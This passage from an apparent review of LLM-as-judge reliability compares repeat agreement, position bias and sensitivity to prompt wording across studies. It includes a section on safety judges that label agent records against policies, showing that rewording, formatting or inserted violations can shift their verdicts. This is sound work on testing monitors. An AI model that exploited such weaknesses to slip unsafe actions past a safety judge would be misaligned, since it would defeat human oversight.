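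Results for Claude Haiku 4.5 come from several studies and are just as uneven. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, only 0.13 per cent of Haiku's verdicts on Arena-Hard changed from run to run, compared with 5 to 10 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that Haiku strongly prefers the second position when comparing summaries. Swapping the summaries changed its verdict in 908 comparisons. It picked the second position both times in 794 of these and the first position both times in only one. DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose verdicts on coherence were so inconsistent across repeated runs, changed its verdict after a swap in only 142 comparisons and had a much weaker preference for the second position.

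Haiku seems consistent but strongly biased by position, while the other model seems noisy but nearly unbiased. Haiku's strong bias may be specific to the first setup, though, because Norman and colleagues found a position bias of only 0.041 for it with a different prompt and different items.

### Reasoning models and the newest releases

Both large comparisons suppressed the judges' reasoning where the provider allowed it. Norman and colleagues did this to keep the judges comparable and to stop long reasoning from using up the space for the verdict. For example, they switched reasoning off for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 and limited Gemini 3.1 Pro to 128 reasoning tokens. They had predicted that these three models would have position biases below 0.05 because they were built to reason, but only Gemini's bias was that low. These results hardly test the prediction, since the models had little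 or no chance to reason.

The figures therefore describe judges that answer almost immediately. Reasoning could make a judge less sensitive to framing by giving it time to compare the answers properly, but it could also make repeats less consistent, because small early differences can grow as the text gets longer. Neither study shows which effect is larger.

The comparisons also don't cover the newest models. The latest dated versions in JudgeSense are from July and August 2026, and no published study appears to have measured both repeat agreement and sensitivity to framing on a model released since the start of September. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) includes GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 among its judges, but it tests whether they favour their own answers to medical questions. *Judge Reliability Harness* provides software for testing judges under rewording, reformatting and other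 changes. Its preliminary trial covered only four judges and found none that was reliable in every setting. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash differ so much that an evaluator can't assume a new model will behave like its predecessor on either measure.

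## Do the two figures describe the model or the setup it runs in?

The comparisons between models kept the instructions, output format and means of access as constant as possible. When an evaluator keeps the same model and varies those instead, repeat agreement and sensitivity to framing can change as much as they do between models. The most detailed evidence comes from Yorke's October 2026 experiment with a single judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

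### One judge, eight setups

Yorke used 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, 253 on coding and 247 on mathematics, with fixed answers from two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini. The judge saw each pair of answers in both orders and chose one of five labels each time, from "A is significantly better" to "B is significantly better", with a tie in the middle. Yorke scored the labels from −2 to 2, with positive numbers favouring GPT-4.1 mini, and averaged the two orders. A positive average counts as a win for GPT-4.1 mini, a negative one as a loss and zero as a tie. If $\bar{s}$ is the mean of these averages over all prompts, then

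$$\text{aggregate score} = 50 + 25\,\bar{s}$$

so a score of 50 means that the two models are level.

The eight setups combine three choices. The judge applies either Arena-Hard's own criteria or criteria that put accuracy first. It either reasons before its verdict or gives only the label. The prompt either doesn't state the type of task or describes it as coding assistance. The default setup uses Arena-Hard's criteria, with reasoning and no task description. Yorke ran the default three times and each of the others twice, all on one day, at temperature zero and with a dated model version.

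| Setup | Aggregate score | Ties | Repeat disagreement | Outcomes that differ from default | Excess disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 53.45 | 18.5% | 21.2% | – | – |
| Coding description | 53.87 | 18.2% | 17.7% | 23.3% | 3.8 points |
| Accuracy first | 52.96 | 21.1% | 19.3% | 26.9% | 6.7 points |
| Accuracy first, coding description | 53.09 | 19.3% | 19.3% | 28.2% | 7.9 points |
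| Label only | 49.36 | 43.5% | 5.6% | 41.6% | 28.2 points |
| Label only, coding description | 49.92 | 41.0% | 7.0% | 37.7% | 23.6 points |
| Accuracy first, label only | 49.48 | 52.7% | 2.0% | 46.6% | 35.0 points |
| Accuracy first, label only, coding description | 49.74 | 50.6% | 3.4% | 44.3% | 32.0 points |

The three default runs scored 52.82, 54.02 and 53.50, so an unchanged rerun moved the aggregate by about a point. Yet each pair of runs gave different outcomes for an average of 21.2 per cent of the prompts. This is high compared with *Pinned and Still Unstable*, which also used temperature zero and in which none of the four judges reached 10 per cent. Yorke chose two models whose published comparison was close to even, which produces many near-ties. Each outcome also depends on two calls, either of which can change it.

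Asking for the label alone cut repeat disagreement to 5.6 per cent, but it also changed 41.6 per cent of the outcomes, 28.2 points more than repeats of the two setups would. An evaluator who chose among these setups by repeat agreement would pick the accuracy-first, label-only version. Its outcomes stay the same on repeat 98 per cent of the time, but more than half the prompts produce no winner.

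Most of the results that changed under the label-only setup became ties. About 31 per cent of prompts became ties, 6 per cent stopped being ties, and 4 per cent switched winner. Part of the rise in ties could be position bias, because if the judge slightly prefers whichever answer comes first, the results from the two orders average to zero. The tie rate alone can't distinguish this from the judge finding the answers equally good.

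Removing the reasoning probably accounts for most of the gain in repeatability, because it leaves less text for small rounding differences to alter. The label-only setup also drops the default instructions for the judge to write its own answer first and to correct mistakes, so the two accuracy-first versions are a better comparison. Apart from the reasoning step, they differ by little more than one sentence about helpfulness and safety, and repeat disagreement still falls from 19.3 to 2.0 per cent. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) reports a similar result for a judge that checked 400 code changes against fixed criteria five times. Its verdicts varied less with reasoning switched off than at medium effort. Neither study shows which setting gives more accurate verdicts.

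### Three baselines, three estimates

The excess again depends on which setup the repeats come from. This table shows the excess, in percentage points, for the three setups that differ from the default in one choice.

| Change from default | Baseline from default only | Average of both | Baseline from altered setup only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 20.5 | 28.2 | 36.0 |
| Accuracy first | 5.7 | 6.7 | 7.6 |
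| Coding description | 2.1 | 3.8 | 5.6 |

The estimates differ most for the label-only setup, but for the coding description, whether there is a clear effect depends on the baseline. The 95 per cent interval is −0.2 to 4.5 points with the default's repeats alone and 1.8 to 6.0 points with both sets of repeats.

Even the larger estimate for the coding description should be interpreted carefully, because the description is false for the mathematics prompts. The excess was 5.5 points on those prompts and 2.2 points on the coding prompts, where the description is true and the interval includes zero. Much of the effect may therefore be a reaction to wrong information about the task.

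### Why the aggregate score hardly moves

Changes in opposite directions cancel in the average. Between the first two default runs, 105 prompts changed outcome, 56 towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini, a difference of only 7. If each change were equally likely to go either way, the difference would typically be about 8. With four times as many prompts, there would be about four times as many changes, but the difference would typically only double, so the aggregate score would move half as far.

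*RubricAtlas* (2026), which uses language models to check reports by AI research agents against lists of criteria, gives figures for this averaging. It estimates that the score of one report varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4.1 points, while an agent's average over 98 tasks varies by only 0.42. This is what independent noise would produce, since averaging over 98 tasks divides it by $\sqrt{98}$, or about 9.9. (The repeat also shortened part of the instructions, so the 4.1 points may include a small framing effect.)

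The effects of framing may also cancel out, but a larger sample doesn't make them cancel. In Yorke's experiment, putting accuracy first changed more than a quarter of the outcomes but moved the score by only 0.49 points. Asking for the label alone lowered the score by 4.09 points, which turned GPT-4.1 mini's small lead into a near tie.

Replacing the judge can also leave the average almost unchanged. In an earlier experiment in May 2026, Yorke replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash under the default instructions. The score moved by 0.18 points, but 38.3 per cent of the outcomes changed. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the score fell by 3.97 points and 35.0 per cent of the outcomes changed. Changing GPT-4.1's instructions to ask for the label alone altered 41.6 per cent of outcomes, more than either change of model. This comparison is rough, because Yorke ran each substitute only once and through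 different software.

A small change in the average can still matter. The average changed by 1.21 points between the first two default runs, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.05 to 2.39. If Yorke had reworded the instructions between those runs, the result would have looked like a small but significant framing effect. Small changes can also alter a model's leaderboard rank where scores are close. On a leaderboard of 28 models, GPT-4.1 mini would have ranked 11th, 7th and 11th in the three default runs.

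### Near-ties and uses of single verdicts

The unstable outcomes are concentrated among the close comparisons. Yorke measured how strongly the default judge preferred one answer in one run, then counted changes between the other two:

| Strength of preference (0 to 2) | Outcomes changed by an unchanged rerun |
|---|---|
| 0 (tie) | 43.4% |
| 0.5 | 33.8% |
| 1 | 17.6% |
| 1.5 | 4.3% |
| 2 | 5.5% |

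When the result is an exact tie, a one-step change in either label creates a winner. When the judge strongly prefers the same answer in both orders, the labels have to change by four steps in total before the win becomes a tie.

The rule for combining the two orders makes close cases slightly less stable. When one order gives a tie and the other a slight preference, the average is half a point, which counts as a win for the preferred model. Counting these cases as ties would lower the default's repeat disagreement only from 21.2 to 19.3 per cent.

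Changing the instructions also affected close comparisons most. Averaged over the seven altered setups, it raised disagreement above the level between repeats by 18.8 points for ties, 23.4 for preferences of strength 1 and about 8 to 10 for the strongest preferences. The increase was smaller for ties than for preferences of strength 1 partly because tied prompts already change so often on a rerun that a new framing can add less disagreement. Label-only judging also mostly turned weak preferences into ties, which can't affect prompts that were already tied.

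Changed outcomes that cancel out matter little to an evaluator who wants to know which of two models is better overall, but they are a problem for someone who acts on each verdict. In Yorke's experiment, only 131 of the 496 prompts with complete results kept the same outcome in all 17 runs. If a developer ran the default setup before and after an update that changed none of her model's answers, and got the results of Yorke's first two runs, 49 prompts would seem to have got worse. Individual verdicts also matter when they are used as training labels for another model or to decide which responses a person reviews for safety. Yorke didn't test these uses, and a judge that classifies single responses may have a different error rate from one that compares two.

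One of the prompts was a programming problem with three worked examples, so Yorke could test both models' programs on them. GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three and o3-mini's passed all three, yet the default judge gave GPT-4.1 mini a decisive win. o3-mini's program won under the accuracy-first criteria, with both substitute judges, and when Yorke repeated the default setup in August. This is a single case, but an evaluator who had stopped after the first default run would have recorded the wrong winner, with no sign that the result was in doubt.

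### The same model inside an agent harness

How a request reaches the model can also change both figures. Bellibatlu and colleagues first tested Claude Haiku 4.5 through a direct connection, with one item per request and a temperature of zero. They then sent the same items and instructions through an agent harness, software that runs a model as an agent. The harness handled items in batches of fifty and gave no control over temperature. Each cell below shows the result for the direct connection first and the harness second.

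| Task | Repeat agreement | Agreement across wordings | Excess disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 1.000 → 0.910 | 0.956 → 0.900 | 4.4 → 1.0 points |
| Coherence | 0.998 → 0.684 | 0.792 → 0.560 | 20.6 → 12.4 points |
| Relevance | 0.990 → 0.829 | 0.930 → 0.800 | 5.8 → 2.9 points |
| Preference | 0.965 → 0.881 | 0.896 → 0.869 | 8.1 → 1.2 points |

Haiku's verdicts were less dependable in the harness. Two wordings of the coherence question gave different ratings for 44 per cent of summaries there, compared with 21 per cent through the direct connection. The excess still shrank by between 40 and 86 per cent, because repeat agreement fell further than agreement across wordings on every task. By that measure alone, the harness seems to make Haiku less sensitive to wording.

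Lost or unreadable replies don't explain the fall, because every batch in the final data contained all its verdicts. Bellibatlu and colleagues also confirmed that the repeated prompts were identical. They suggest that the harness amplifies uncertainty already present in the task, because sampling noise alone would have harmed judgements of factuality and coherence alike. But sampling noise changes a verdict only when two verdicts have similar probabilities, which is probably more common with five ratings than with a yes-or-no question. Ordinary sampling at a temperature above zero could therefore produce the same pattern.

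Batching is another possible cause. The model gives all the verdicts in a batch in one reply, so an early difference can affect many later verdicts. The verdicts within a batch are therefore not independent, and the 250 coherence items fill only five batches. The test can't separate the effects of batching from those of temperature.

This comparison uses only one model, as does Yorke's comparison of instructions. Later versions of Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus also had low repeat agreement on coherence in the harness, at 0.616 and 0.848, but repeated at least 97 per cent of their factuality verdicts. Bellibatlu and colleagues have no results for those versions through a direct connection, so these figures don't show how much the harness affected their agreement.

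### The format of the question

In a third comparison, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested Jev, a "decision model" that writes no text and, like a classifier, returns a probability for each permitted answer. Jev made five passes over 819 questions about whether a student's chemistry answer met a given criterion. One format presented the criterion alone as a yes-or-no question. Another added a fixed instruction with definitions of "met" and "unmet", and a third offered "met", "unmet" and "cannot assess" as options.

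The verdicts were about equally repeatable in the two formats with definitions. The five passes were not unanimous on 2.9 per cent of questions in the yes-or-no format and 3.3 per cent in the format with three options. Any two passes therefore disagreed on only 1 to 2 per cent. The repeatability of the probabilities behind the verdicts varied much more by format. All five passes gave identical probabilities for 35.8 per cent of questions with the three options, but for only 4.2 per cent with the bare criterion. This is a strict test, because even a difference in the last decimal place counts. Verdicts changed only on questions where the average probability of "met" was within 0.1 of one half.

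Adding the fixed instruction to the yes-or-no question had a much larger effect than repeating the question. It reduced the share of "met" verdicts from 78.4 to 67.9 per cent, so at least a tenth of all verdicts changed, and it raised accuracy from 69.4 to 80.1 per cent. On a set of health conversations, the same instruction raised Jev's accuracy by only 1.0 point and lowered that of Perplexity's Decider, another decision model, by 7.6 points. The effect of the instruction therefore depends on the model and the items.

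### What to name with each figure

Evaluators who report a repeat-agreement or framing figure should also give the judge's exact version and full instructions, including the permitted verdicts and whether the judge reasons first. If they combine several calls into one outcome, they should state the rule for doing so. They should also report the temperature and how they accessed the model, including how many items share a request. Rao and Callison-Burch, for example, had to run OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at a temperature of 1.0, and in a small check it repeated 71 of 82 verdicts.

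These experiments don't show which detail matters most, because the largest differences came from changing several at once. An evaluator who moves a judge into a harness or rewrites its output format therefore needs to measure both figures again.

The items also need to be described, because they can change repeat agreement even when the judge stays the same. In *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (2026), one version of a judge rechecked 2,778 exam questions written by AI. Its verdicts changed on 2.6 per cent of questions with several correct options, 6.2 per cent of ordinary multiple-choice questions and 6.6 per cent of fill-in-the-blank questions. The questions were not a random sample, because some were rechecked after technical errors. Yorke's two models were nearly even, and two models further apart in quality would probably give fewer changed outcomes.

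## When should a change of framing change the verdict?

A judge that labels every agent's record "safe" never changes its verdict under repetition or rewording. Its excess disagreement is zero, so it passes any test that only checks whether verdicts stay the same. A less obvious case is a judge that applies a fixed standard of safety and ignores the policy in the prompt. Its verdicts might be sensible, but an organisation that tightened its policy would get the same ones as before. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) reports a related result from a 102-row study, which met every requirement for behaviour on cloned inputs but missed both strict requirements for usefulness.

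Whether a verdict should change depends on how the new framing changes the question. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning gives no reason for a different verdict, and neither does swapping the order of two answers. A stricter policy does give a reason, but only for changing a verdict from "safe" to "unsafe". New information is harder to classify. The line about the lobbyist may bear on whether to trust a claim, but arguably not on how well someone has argued it. Camuffo and colleagues asked for an activist's view of a company instead of an investor's, which is a different question.

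A fair test should therefore check both that verdicts stay the same under equivalent rewrites and that they move in the right direction when the standard changes. Weng and colleagues built their study of safety judges around these two requirements and added a third, that any remaining instability should occur mainly on records that people disagree about.

### One safety policy, rewritten several ways

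Each judge read the record of an agent's actions together with a policy and answered "safe" or "unsafe". Under the policy, a record was unsafe if the agent did any of six things, such as helping with illegal activity, sharing user data without authorisation or taking a consequential step that the user hadn't verified. Of the 500 records, 300 came from ASSEBench and 200 from R-Judge, both public collections. GPT-5.4-mini judged all 500, and three other small, cheap models judged 200 to 300 each. The judges ran at temperature zero and saw each of their records three times with the original policy and once with each of five rewrites of it.

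Three of the five types of rewrite were meant to be equivalent to the original clause. For the clause "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization", the first type changes the syntax, for example by making "private information" the subject. The second replaces words with synonyms. The third moves the exception to the front, so that the clause first allows authorised sharing and then calls anything else a violation. The other two types change the standard slightly, one by weakening "must not" to "should avoid" and the other by describing safe behaviour before unsafe behaviour.

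In a separate test, the judges applied a strict and a lenient policy to 200 ASSEBench records. Under the strict policy, judges should allow no exceptions and answer "unsafe" when in doubt. Under the lenient one, they should look for clear and significant violations and lean towards "safe" in borderline cases.

The middle columns of this table show excess disagreement in percentage points for the equivalent rewrites.

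| Judge | Repeat disagreement | Syntax | Synonyms | Exception moved | All three | Verdicts changed, strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 3.5 | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 7.6 | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 59.0% |

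Weng and colleagues report that equivalent rewrites changed up to 9.1 per cent of verdicts beyond the repeat baseline. This is DeepSeek's figure for moved exceptions, and it held up well, at 9.5 points when they collected the data again and 7.2 under a second policy with a different structure. Gemini's figure for changed syntax is higher, at 10.4 points, and is the only one in the table whose whole confidence interval lies above their 5-point threshold for practical importance. But it fell to 2.1 in the later collection, perhaps because Google had updated the model.

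GPT-5.4-mini shows why repeating identical requests is necessary. It changed about 7 to 9 per cent of its verdicts under each rewrite, so without a baseline it would have looked about as sensitive as DeepSeek and Gemini. But its verdicts also changed on 6.8 per cent of identical requests, leaving an average excess of 1.1 points, which is not statistically significant. This average combines an excess of 3.2 points on ASSEBench (95 per cent interval 1.2 to 5.2) with the negative excess on R-Judge, which may come from the choice of baseline, so it is weak evidence that rewording has no effect on this judge.

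OpenAI's flagship GPT-5.6 model, Sol, showed no excess under any equivalent rewrite except syntax, where the excess rounded to zero. Using the majority of the three original runs as the baseline may have lowered Sol's figures, but correcting for this would raise its overall estimate to at most about 2.4 points. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one large model tested on 200 records.

Under the second policy, GPT-5.4-mini's excess went from the smallest of the four small judges to the largest, at 6.1 points. Haiku's excess fell to 0.5 points, while its repeat disagreement rose from 0.7 to 7.6 per cent. A judge that seems insensitive to wording under one policy may therefore be sensitive to it under another.

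Details irrelevant to safety also affected the verdicts. Adding a version number, a review date and similar notes to the policy changed between 2.5 and 10.5 per cent of the small judges' verdicts. These figures include run-to-run noise, but 35 of the 43 changes went from "safe" to "unsafe", whereas noise would usually produce changes in both directions. The notes may have made the policy seem more official and therefore stricter.

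### Moving in the right direction, but how far?

All five judges responded to the change from strict to lenient. Of the 516 verdicts that changed, 515 went from "unsafe" to "safe". To measure direction, Weng and colleagues divide the number of changes in the expected direction by the number of all changes. If $s$ verdicts go from "unsafe" to "safe" and $u$ go the other way,

$$R_{\text{dir}} = \frac{s}{s+u}$$

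The ratio was 122/123, or 0.992, for GPT-5.4-mini and exactly 1 for the others. These judges clearly don't ignore the policy.

The table doesn't support the study's central claim that judges react to meaningful and meaningless changes "with comparable strength" and cannot tell them apart. Even for Gemini, the lenient policy changed more than three times as many verdicts as the most disruptive equivalent rewrite, and for DeepSeek it changed nearly eight times as many.

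The claim is more plausible for small changes of standard. Across the four small judges, weakening "must not" to "should avoid" produced an excess of −2.5 to 6.1 points, and describing safe behaviour first produced an excess of 0.5 to 9.7 points. The ranges for equivalent rewrites were similar. Haiku's excess was slightly smaller for the weaker wording than for a moved exception. But nobody established how many verdicts such small changes should affect, so the similar figures don't show whether the judges changed too few verdicts after the small changes or too many after the equivalent rewrites.

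The amount of change is also a problem in the strict-to-lenient test, because $R_{\text{dir}}$ does not measure it. ASSEBench gives each record two human labels, one under a strict standard and one under a lenient one. Weng and colleagues call a record "clear" if the labels match and "ambiguous" if they differ. A judge that applied the same standards as the human labellers would change its verdict only on the ambiguous records. The four small judges changed their verdicts on 34 to 78 per cent of the ambiguous records, but also on 30 to 68 per cent of the clear ones. Some of these changes may be reasonable, because the strict and lenient policies in the experiment aren't the ones the labellers used. Still, a shift in the right direction does not show that a judge changed its verdicts by the right amount or on the right records.

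### Clear and ambiguous records

Equivalent rewrites changed verdicts even on clear records, where they shouldn't. The excess on those records was 2.7 points for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3 for Haiku, 3.7 for DeepSeek and about 6.5 for Gemini, all statistically significant. Difficult cases don't explain the effect, because the excess on ambiguous records was only about a point higher for GPT-5.4-mini and Haiku, and slightly lower for DeepSeek.

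In one case that Weng and colleagues describe, an agent republished material from a public-health website, and both human labels were "safe". DeepSeek also labelled the case "safe" in all three repeats and when the policy's syntax changed. It labelled the case "unsafe" when the policy used synonyms, on the grounds that the agent had no permission to use copyrighted text. It also chose "unsafe" when the exception was moved to the front, this time citing the rule on private information as well as copyright.

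A changed verdict can be an improvement. In another of their examples, an agent correctly refused an illegal request, but a judge labelled the record "unsafe" in every repeat. Moving an exception changed the verdict to "safe", which seems correct. The example shows that the judge is unreliable, but to find out whether the new wording did harm, an evaluator has to compare verdicts with correct labels.

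Weng and colleagues also calculate the share of each judge's changed verdicts that are "unreasonable", meaning that they occurred on clear records under equivalent rewrites. The share ranged from 18 to 43 per cent for the small judges and was 31 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's share lowers its Policy Invariance Score, a combined figure that they propose, to the level they call "fragile".

Of Sol's changed verdicts, 31 per cent counted as unreasonable. This is weak evidence against Sol, because the calculation doesn't subtract run-to-run noise, and identical repeats changed its verdicts about as often as the rewrites did. About two-thirds of the ASSEBench records in Sol's sample were clear, and three of the five rewrites were equivalent. If the changed verdicts had fallen at random across records and rewrites, about $\frac{2}{3} \times \frac{3}{5} = 40$ per cent of them would have counted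 as unreasonable, which is more than Sol's share. A better measure is how much more often rewrites changed verdicts on clear records than identical repeats did.

### Who decides that two wordings are equivalent?

The case against a judge depends on the rewrites really being equivalent. Weng and colleagues had three annotators compare each rewrite with the original on six points:

- how strongly it requires or forbids something
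- which behaviour it covers
- which exceptions it allows
- who has to justify an action
- which verdict applies in cases of doubt
- how serious a risk must be to count

A rewrite passed only if all three annotators found all six unchanged. Of the rewrites meant to be equivalent, 97 per cent passed the first time, and the researchers regenerated the rest until they passed.

The procedure is demanding, but the details leave some doubt. The same annotators found all six points unchanged in 30 per cent of the rewrites designed to alter the standard, so they may have missed small differences elsewhere. The number of annotations is also puzzling. The first round covered 500 pairs of all types, but the description suggests that each of the 500 records had its own rewrites, which would make 1,500 equivalent pairs alone.

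The published examples aren't equivalent either. The synonym version of the clause about private information prohibits disclosing "confidential data without confirmed consent", but not all private information is confidential, and an employer can authorise a disclosure without the consent of the person concerned. The version that puts the exception first states that authorised sharing is acceptable, which the original only implies. A judge that took this as permission might reasonably become more lenient, although that can't explain why DeepSeek became stricter in the copyright case.

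If the rewrites had substantially changed the policy, several judges would probably have changed their verdicts on the same records. But for any two judges, the records on which both changed their verdicts made up less than a fifth of those on which either did. This is some evidence that the rewrites were equivalent, although noise would also reduce the overlap, and different judges may find different records borderline.

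Bellibatlu and colleagues took a less laborious approach, using a program to check the paired instructions in their benchmark. It checks that both instructions allow the same answers, that neither reverses the meaning of an answer, that both use vocabulary suited to the task, and that they aren't nearly identical. The second check would catch the reversed "yes" that spoiled the earlier version. None of these checks can show that two instructions call for the same judgement. A further check by a language model found unanimous agreement, but Bellibatlu and colleagues disregard it as circular because the model consulted the code that generated the pairs instead of judging the wording.

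The pairs also differ in ways that the program doesn't rule out. In one relevance instruction the query starts almost halfway through the template, while in another it comes near the beginning, and some pairs differ by more than three school grades in reading difficulty. But there are only 40 pairs, made from 20 short instructions, so a sceptical reader can check them all. A long safety policy with hundreds of clauses would need something closer to the annotators' six-point comparison, which would take much more work.

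### Is a restructured prompt a new instrument?

A more basic objection is that a reworded prompt may not be the same test. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) argue that fully paraphrasing or restructuring a prompt creates "a new measurement instrument", which evaluators should test separately. They therefore made only minimal changes to each prompt. One version had typos in five words, another had three extra line breaks, and a third had synonyms for five verbs or adjectives.

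To compare the versions, they used item response theory, a family of statistical models that testers use to separate a candidate's ability from the properties of the questions. Here the texts take the place of candidates and the prompts take the place of questions. If $Y_{pj}$ is the rating of text $j$ under prompt version $p$, then

$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_j-\beta_{pk})}}$$

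where $\theta_j$ is the text's underlying quality, $\beta_{pk}$ is the quality at which it has an even chance of a rating of $k$ or more, and $\alpha_p$ is how sharply the ratings respond to quality. Quality belongs to the text and stays the same across versions, while the other two quantities can change with the prompt. For each version, Choi and colleagues measure how much quality varies among texts with the same rating. They then divide the standard deviation of this figure across versions by its mean, and accept a result below 0.1.

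None of the seven judges met this standard on every criterion. For summaries of news articles, GPT-4o scored 0.05 or 0.06 on three criteria but 0.29 on coherence. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1.00 or more on every test that involved judging images. These figures may include run-to-run noise, because the study didn't repeat any prompts unchanged, and they don't measure how many ratings changed. But they suggest that even typing errors and line breaks can affect a judge, though a typing error doesn't make a prompt a new instrument.

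The objection is relevant to the largest and most consistent effect in Weng and colleagues' study, since moving exceptions to the front restructures the policy. Replacing words with synonyms, which Choi and colleagues accept as a minimal change, produced an excess of about 1 point or less for every judge except Gemini. An evaluator who reorganises a policy should therefore not assume that results for the old version still apply.

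Weng and colleagues reply that the order of clauses in their policy implies no priority, so a judge should apply the whole policy no matter where an exception appears. This seems right for most uses. Two companies might adopt the same rules, write them in a different order and then compare the share of records judged unsafe. If the order changes the verdicts, those shares aren't comparable, even if the two documents are called separate instruments. Testing each document separately isn't enough to detect this, because a judge's verdicts can be steady under each one but differ between them. Psychologists also compare parallel forms of a test for this reason.

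### Does the sensitivity come from the scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the prompt sensitivity reported for language models comes from the way researchers score answers. They tested seven models on six collections of questions, using 12 prompt templates for each. Researchers often score multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the options instead of reading its reply. With this method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on a set of science questions ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language model read the replies and compared them with the correct answers, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The average correlation between rankings of four open models under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

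This is good evidence that rigid scoring can exaggerate sensitivity. For mathematics problems, where the conventional program could recognise equivalent expressions, its results were as stable as the judge's. But Hua and colleagues changed only the prompts for the models answering the questions, not the judge's instructions. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that knowing how sensitive a judge is becomes more important when it replaces a scoring rule. The judge also had an easy task, since it only had to compare a reply with a known answer.

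Averages can also stay stable while individual answers change. When people marked a sample of the replies, the answers from all 12 templates were either all right or all wrong on 73 per cent of questions overall, and on only 52 per cent in a set of difficult science questions. A single differing result among the 12 is enough to count as a disagreement, and some of the differences could be noise because identical prompts weren't repeated. Even so, the figures don't fit well with the claim that templates have minimal impact on correctness.

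The objection is still a useful warning for studies of judges, because unusable replies can look like changed verdicts. Gemini 3 Flash returned unreadable output in 153 of its 735 comparisons between the original policy and an equivalent rewrite. Leaving these out gives the excess of 7.6 points in the table, while counting them all as changed verdicts gives 26.6. Scoring can't explain the large effect of rewording on coherence ratings, though, because no more than 0.2 per cent of replies were unusable for the judges that Bellibatlu and colleagues counted for that task.

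### Changing the record instead of the policy

A judge could pass both of the policy tests without reading the agent's record at all. If it answered "unsafe" whenever the policy was strict and "safe" whenever it was lenient, its verdicts would hold under equivalent rewrites and always move in the right direction. Catching such a judge requires changes to the record:

| What changes | Meaning stays the same | Meaning changes |
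|---|---|---|
| The policy | Verdict should hold | Verdict should follow the new standard |
| The agent's record or other judged text | Verdict should hold | Verdict should follow the new behaviour |

*Judge Reliability Harness*, from the research organisation RAND Corporation, describes software that covers the second row. One language model edits the text to be judged, another checks the result, and a person can correct it. Some edits change only the layout, wording or length, while others reverse the meaning so that the correct label changes. In agents' records, the software inserts or removes a violation. It also sends the judge unchanged copies to test whether it repeats its verdict.

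In the trial on AgentHarm, a collection of harmful tasks for agents, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 11 of 16 records with an inserted violation, and the other three judges recognised 14 each. Of the 16 records edited to meet the criteria, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 12 correctly, and the others 15 each. This suggests that Opus misses violations and that Gemini flags too many records, but with only 16 records per test, a gap of three could easily be due to chance. People had to correct 14 of the 16 inserted violations, mainly because the editing model's safety training interfered.

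The scores measure agreement with the expected label, not with the judge's earlier verdict, so a judge that repeats the same mistake on every copy loses points on a test of stability. On a collection of school essays, the four judges averaged only 37.5 per cent on unchanged copies. They averaged 35, 40 and 52.5 per cent on three kinds of layout change, which is no sign that layout made them worse. *Judge Reliability Harness* concludes that formatting worsens judges' performance more than paraphrasing does. The results for harmful responses in one collection support this, but in another, on national security and public safety, paraphrasing had a worse effect than any layout change.

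The national-security collection also shows the kind of failure that the objection to invariance tests predicts. The judges averaged 83 per cent on unchanged responses and 72.5 to 82.5 per cent when only the layout changed, but 50 per cent when the edit reversed the correct label. Each average is based on ten responses per judge, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

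## What reduces each kind of instability?

Averaging several runs makes a judge's score steadier but does not remove the effect of framing. If the erratic, framing-sensitive judge of the road-charge argument were run a hundred times on each prompt, its average scores would contain almost no noise, but the averages for the two framings would still differ by two points.

### Splitting the variance

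Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and others developed from older work on test reliability, estimates how much each source of variation contributes to a set of scores. Let $Y_{ifr}$ be the rating of item $i$ under framing $f$ in run $r$. Then

$$Y_{ifr} = \mu + a_i + b_f + c_{if} + e_{ifr}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_i$ is how far item $i$ lies above or below it, $b_f$ is the amount by which framing $f$ raises or lowers all ratings, $c_{if}$ is the extra effect of that framing on that item, and $e_{ifr}$ is run-to-run noise. The variances of the last four terms are the item, framing, item-by-framing and run components. If a stern instruction takes one point off every essay, it adds only to the framing component. If it takes two points off essays with spelling mistakes and none off the others, it also adds to the item-by-framing component.

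An evaluator who wants to compare items can ignore the framing component as long as she uses the same framings for all of them, because it shifts every item equally. With $m$ framings and $k$ runs of each, the error variance of an item's average rating is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{error}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item} \times \text{framing}}}{m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{mk}$$

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on evaluating AI systems, gives a more general version that covers several sources of error at once. Suppose, for example, that the item-by-framing component is 0.09, the run component is 0.16, and the evaluator can make twelve calls per item.

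| Design | Error from item-by-framing effects | Error from runs | Total | Standard error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One framing, twelve runs | 0.090 | 0.013 | 0.103 | 0.32 |
| Three framings, four runs each | 0.030 | 0.013 | 0.043 | 0.21 |
| Twelve framings, one run each | 0.008 | 0.013 | 0.021 | 0.14 |

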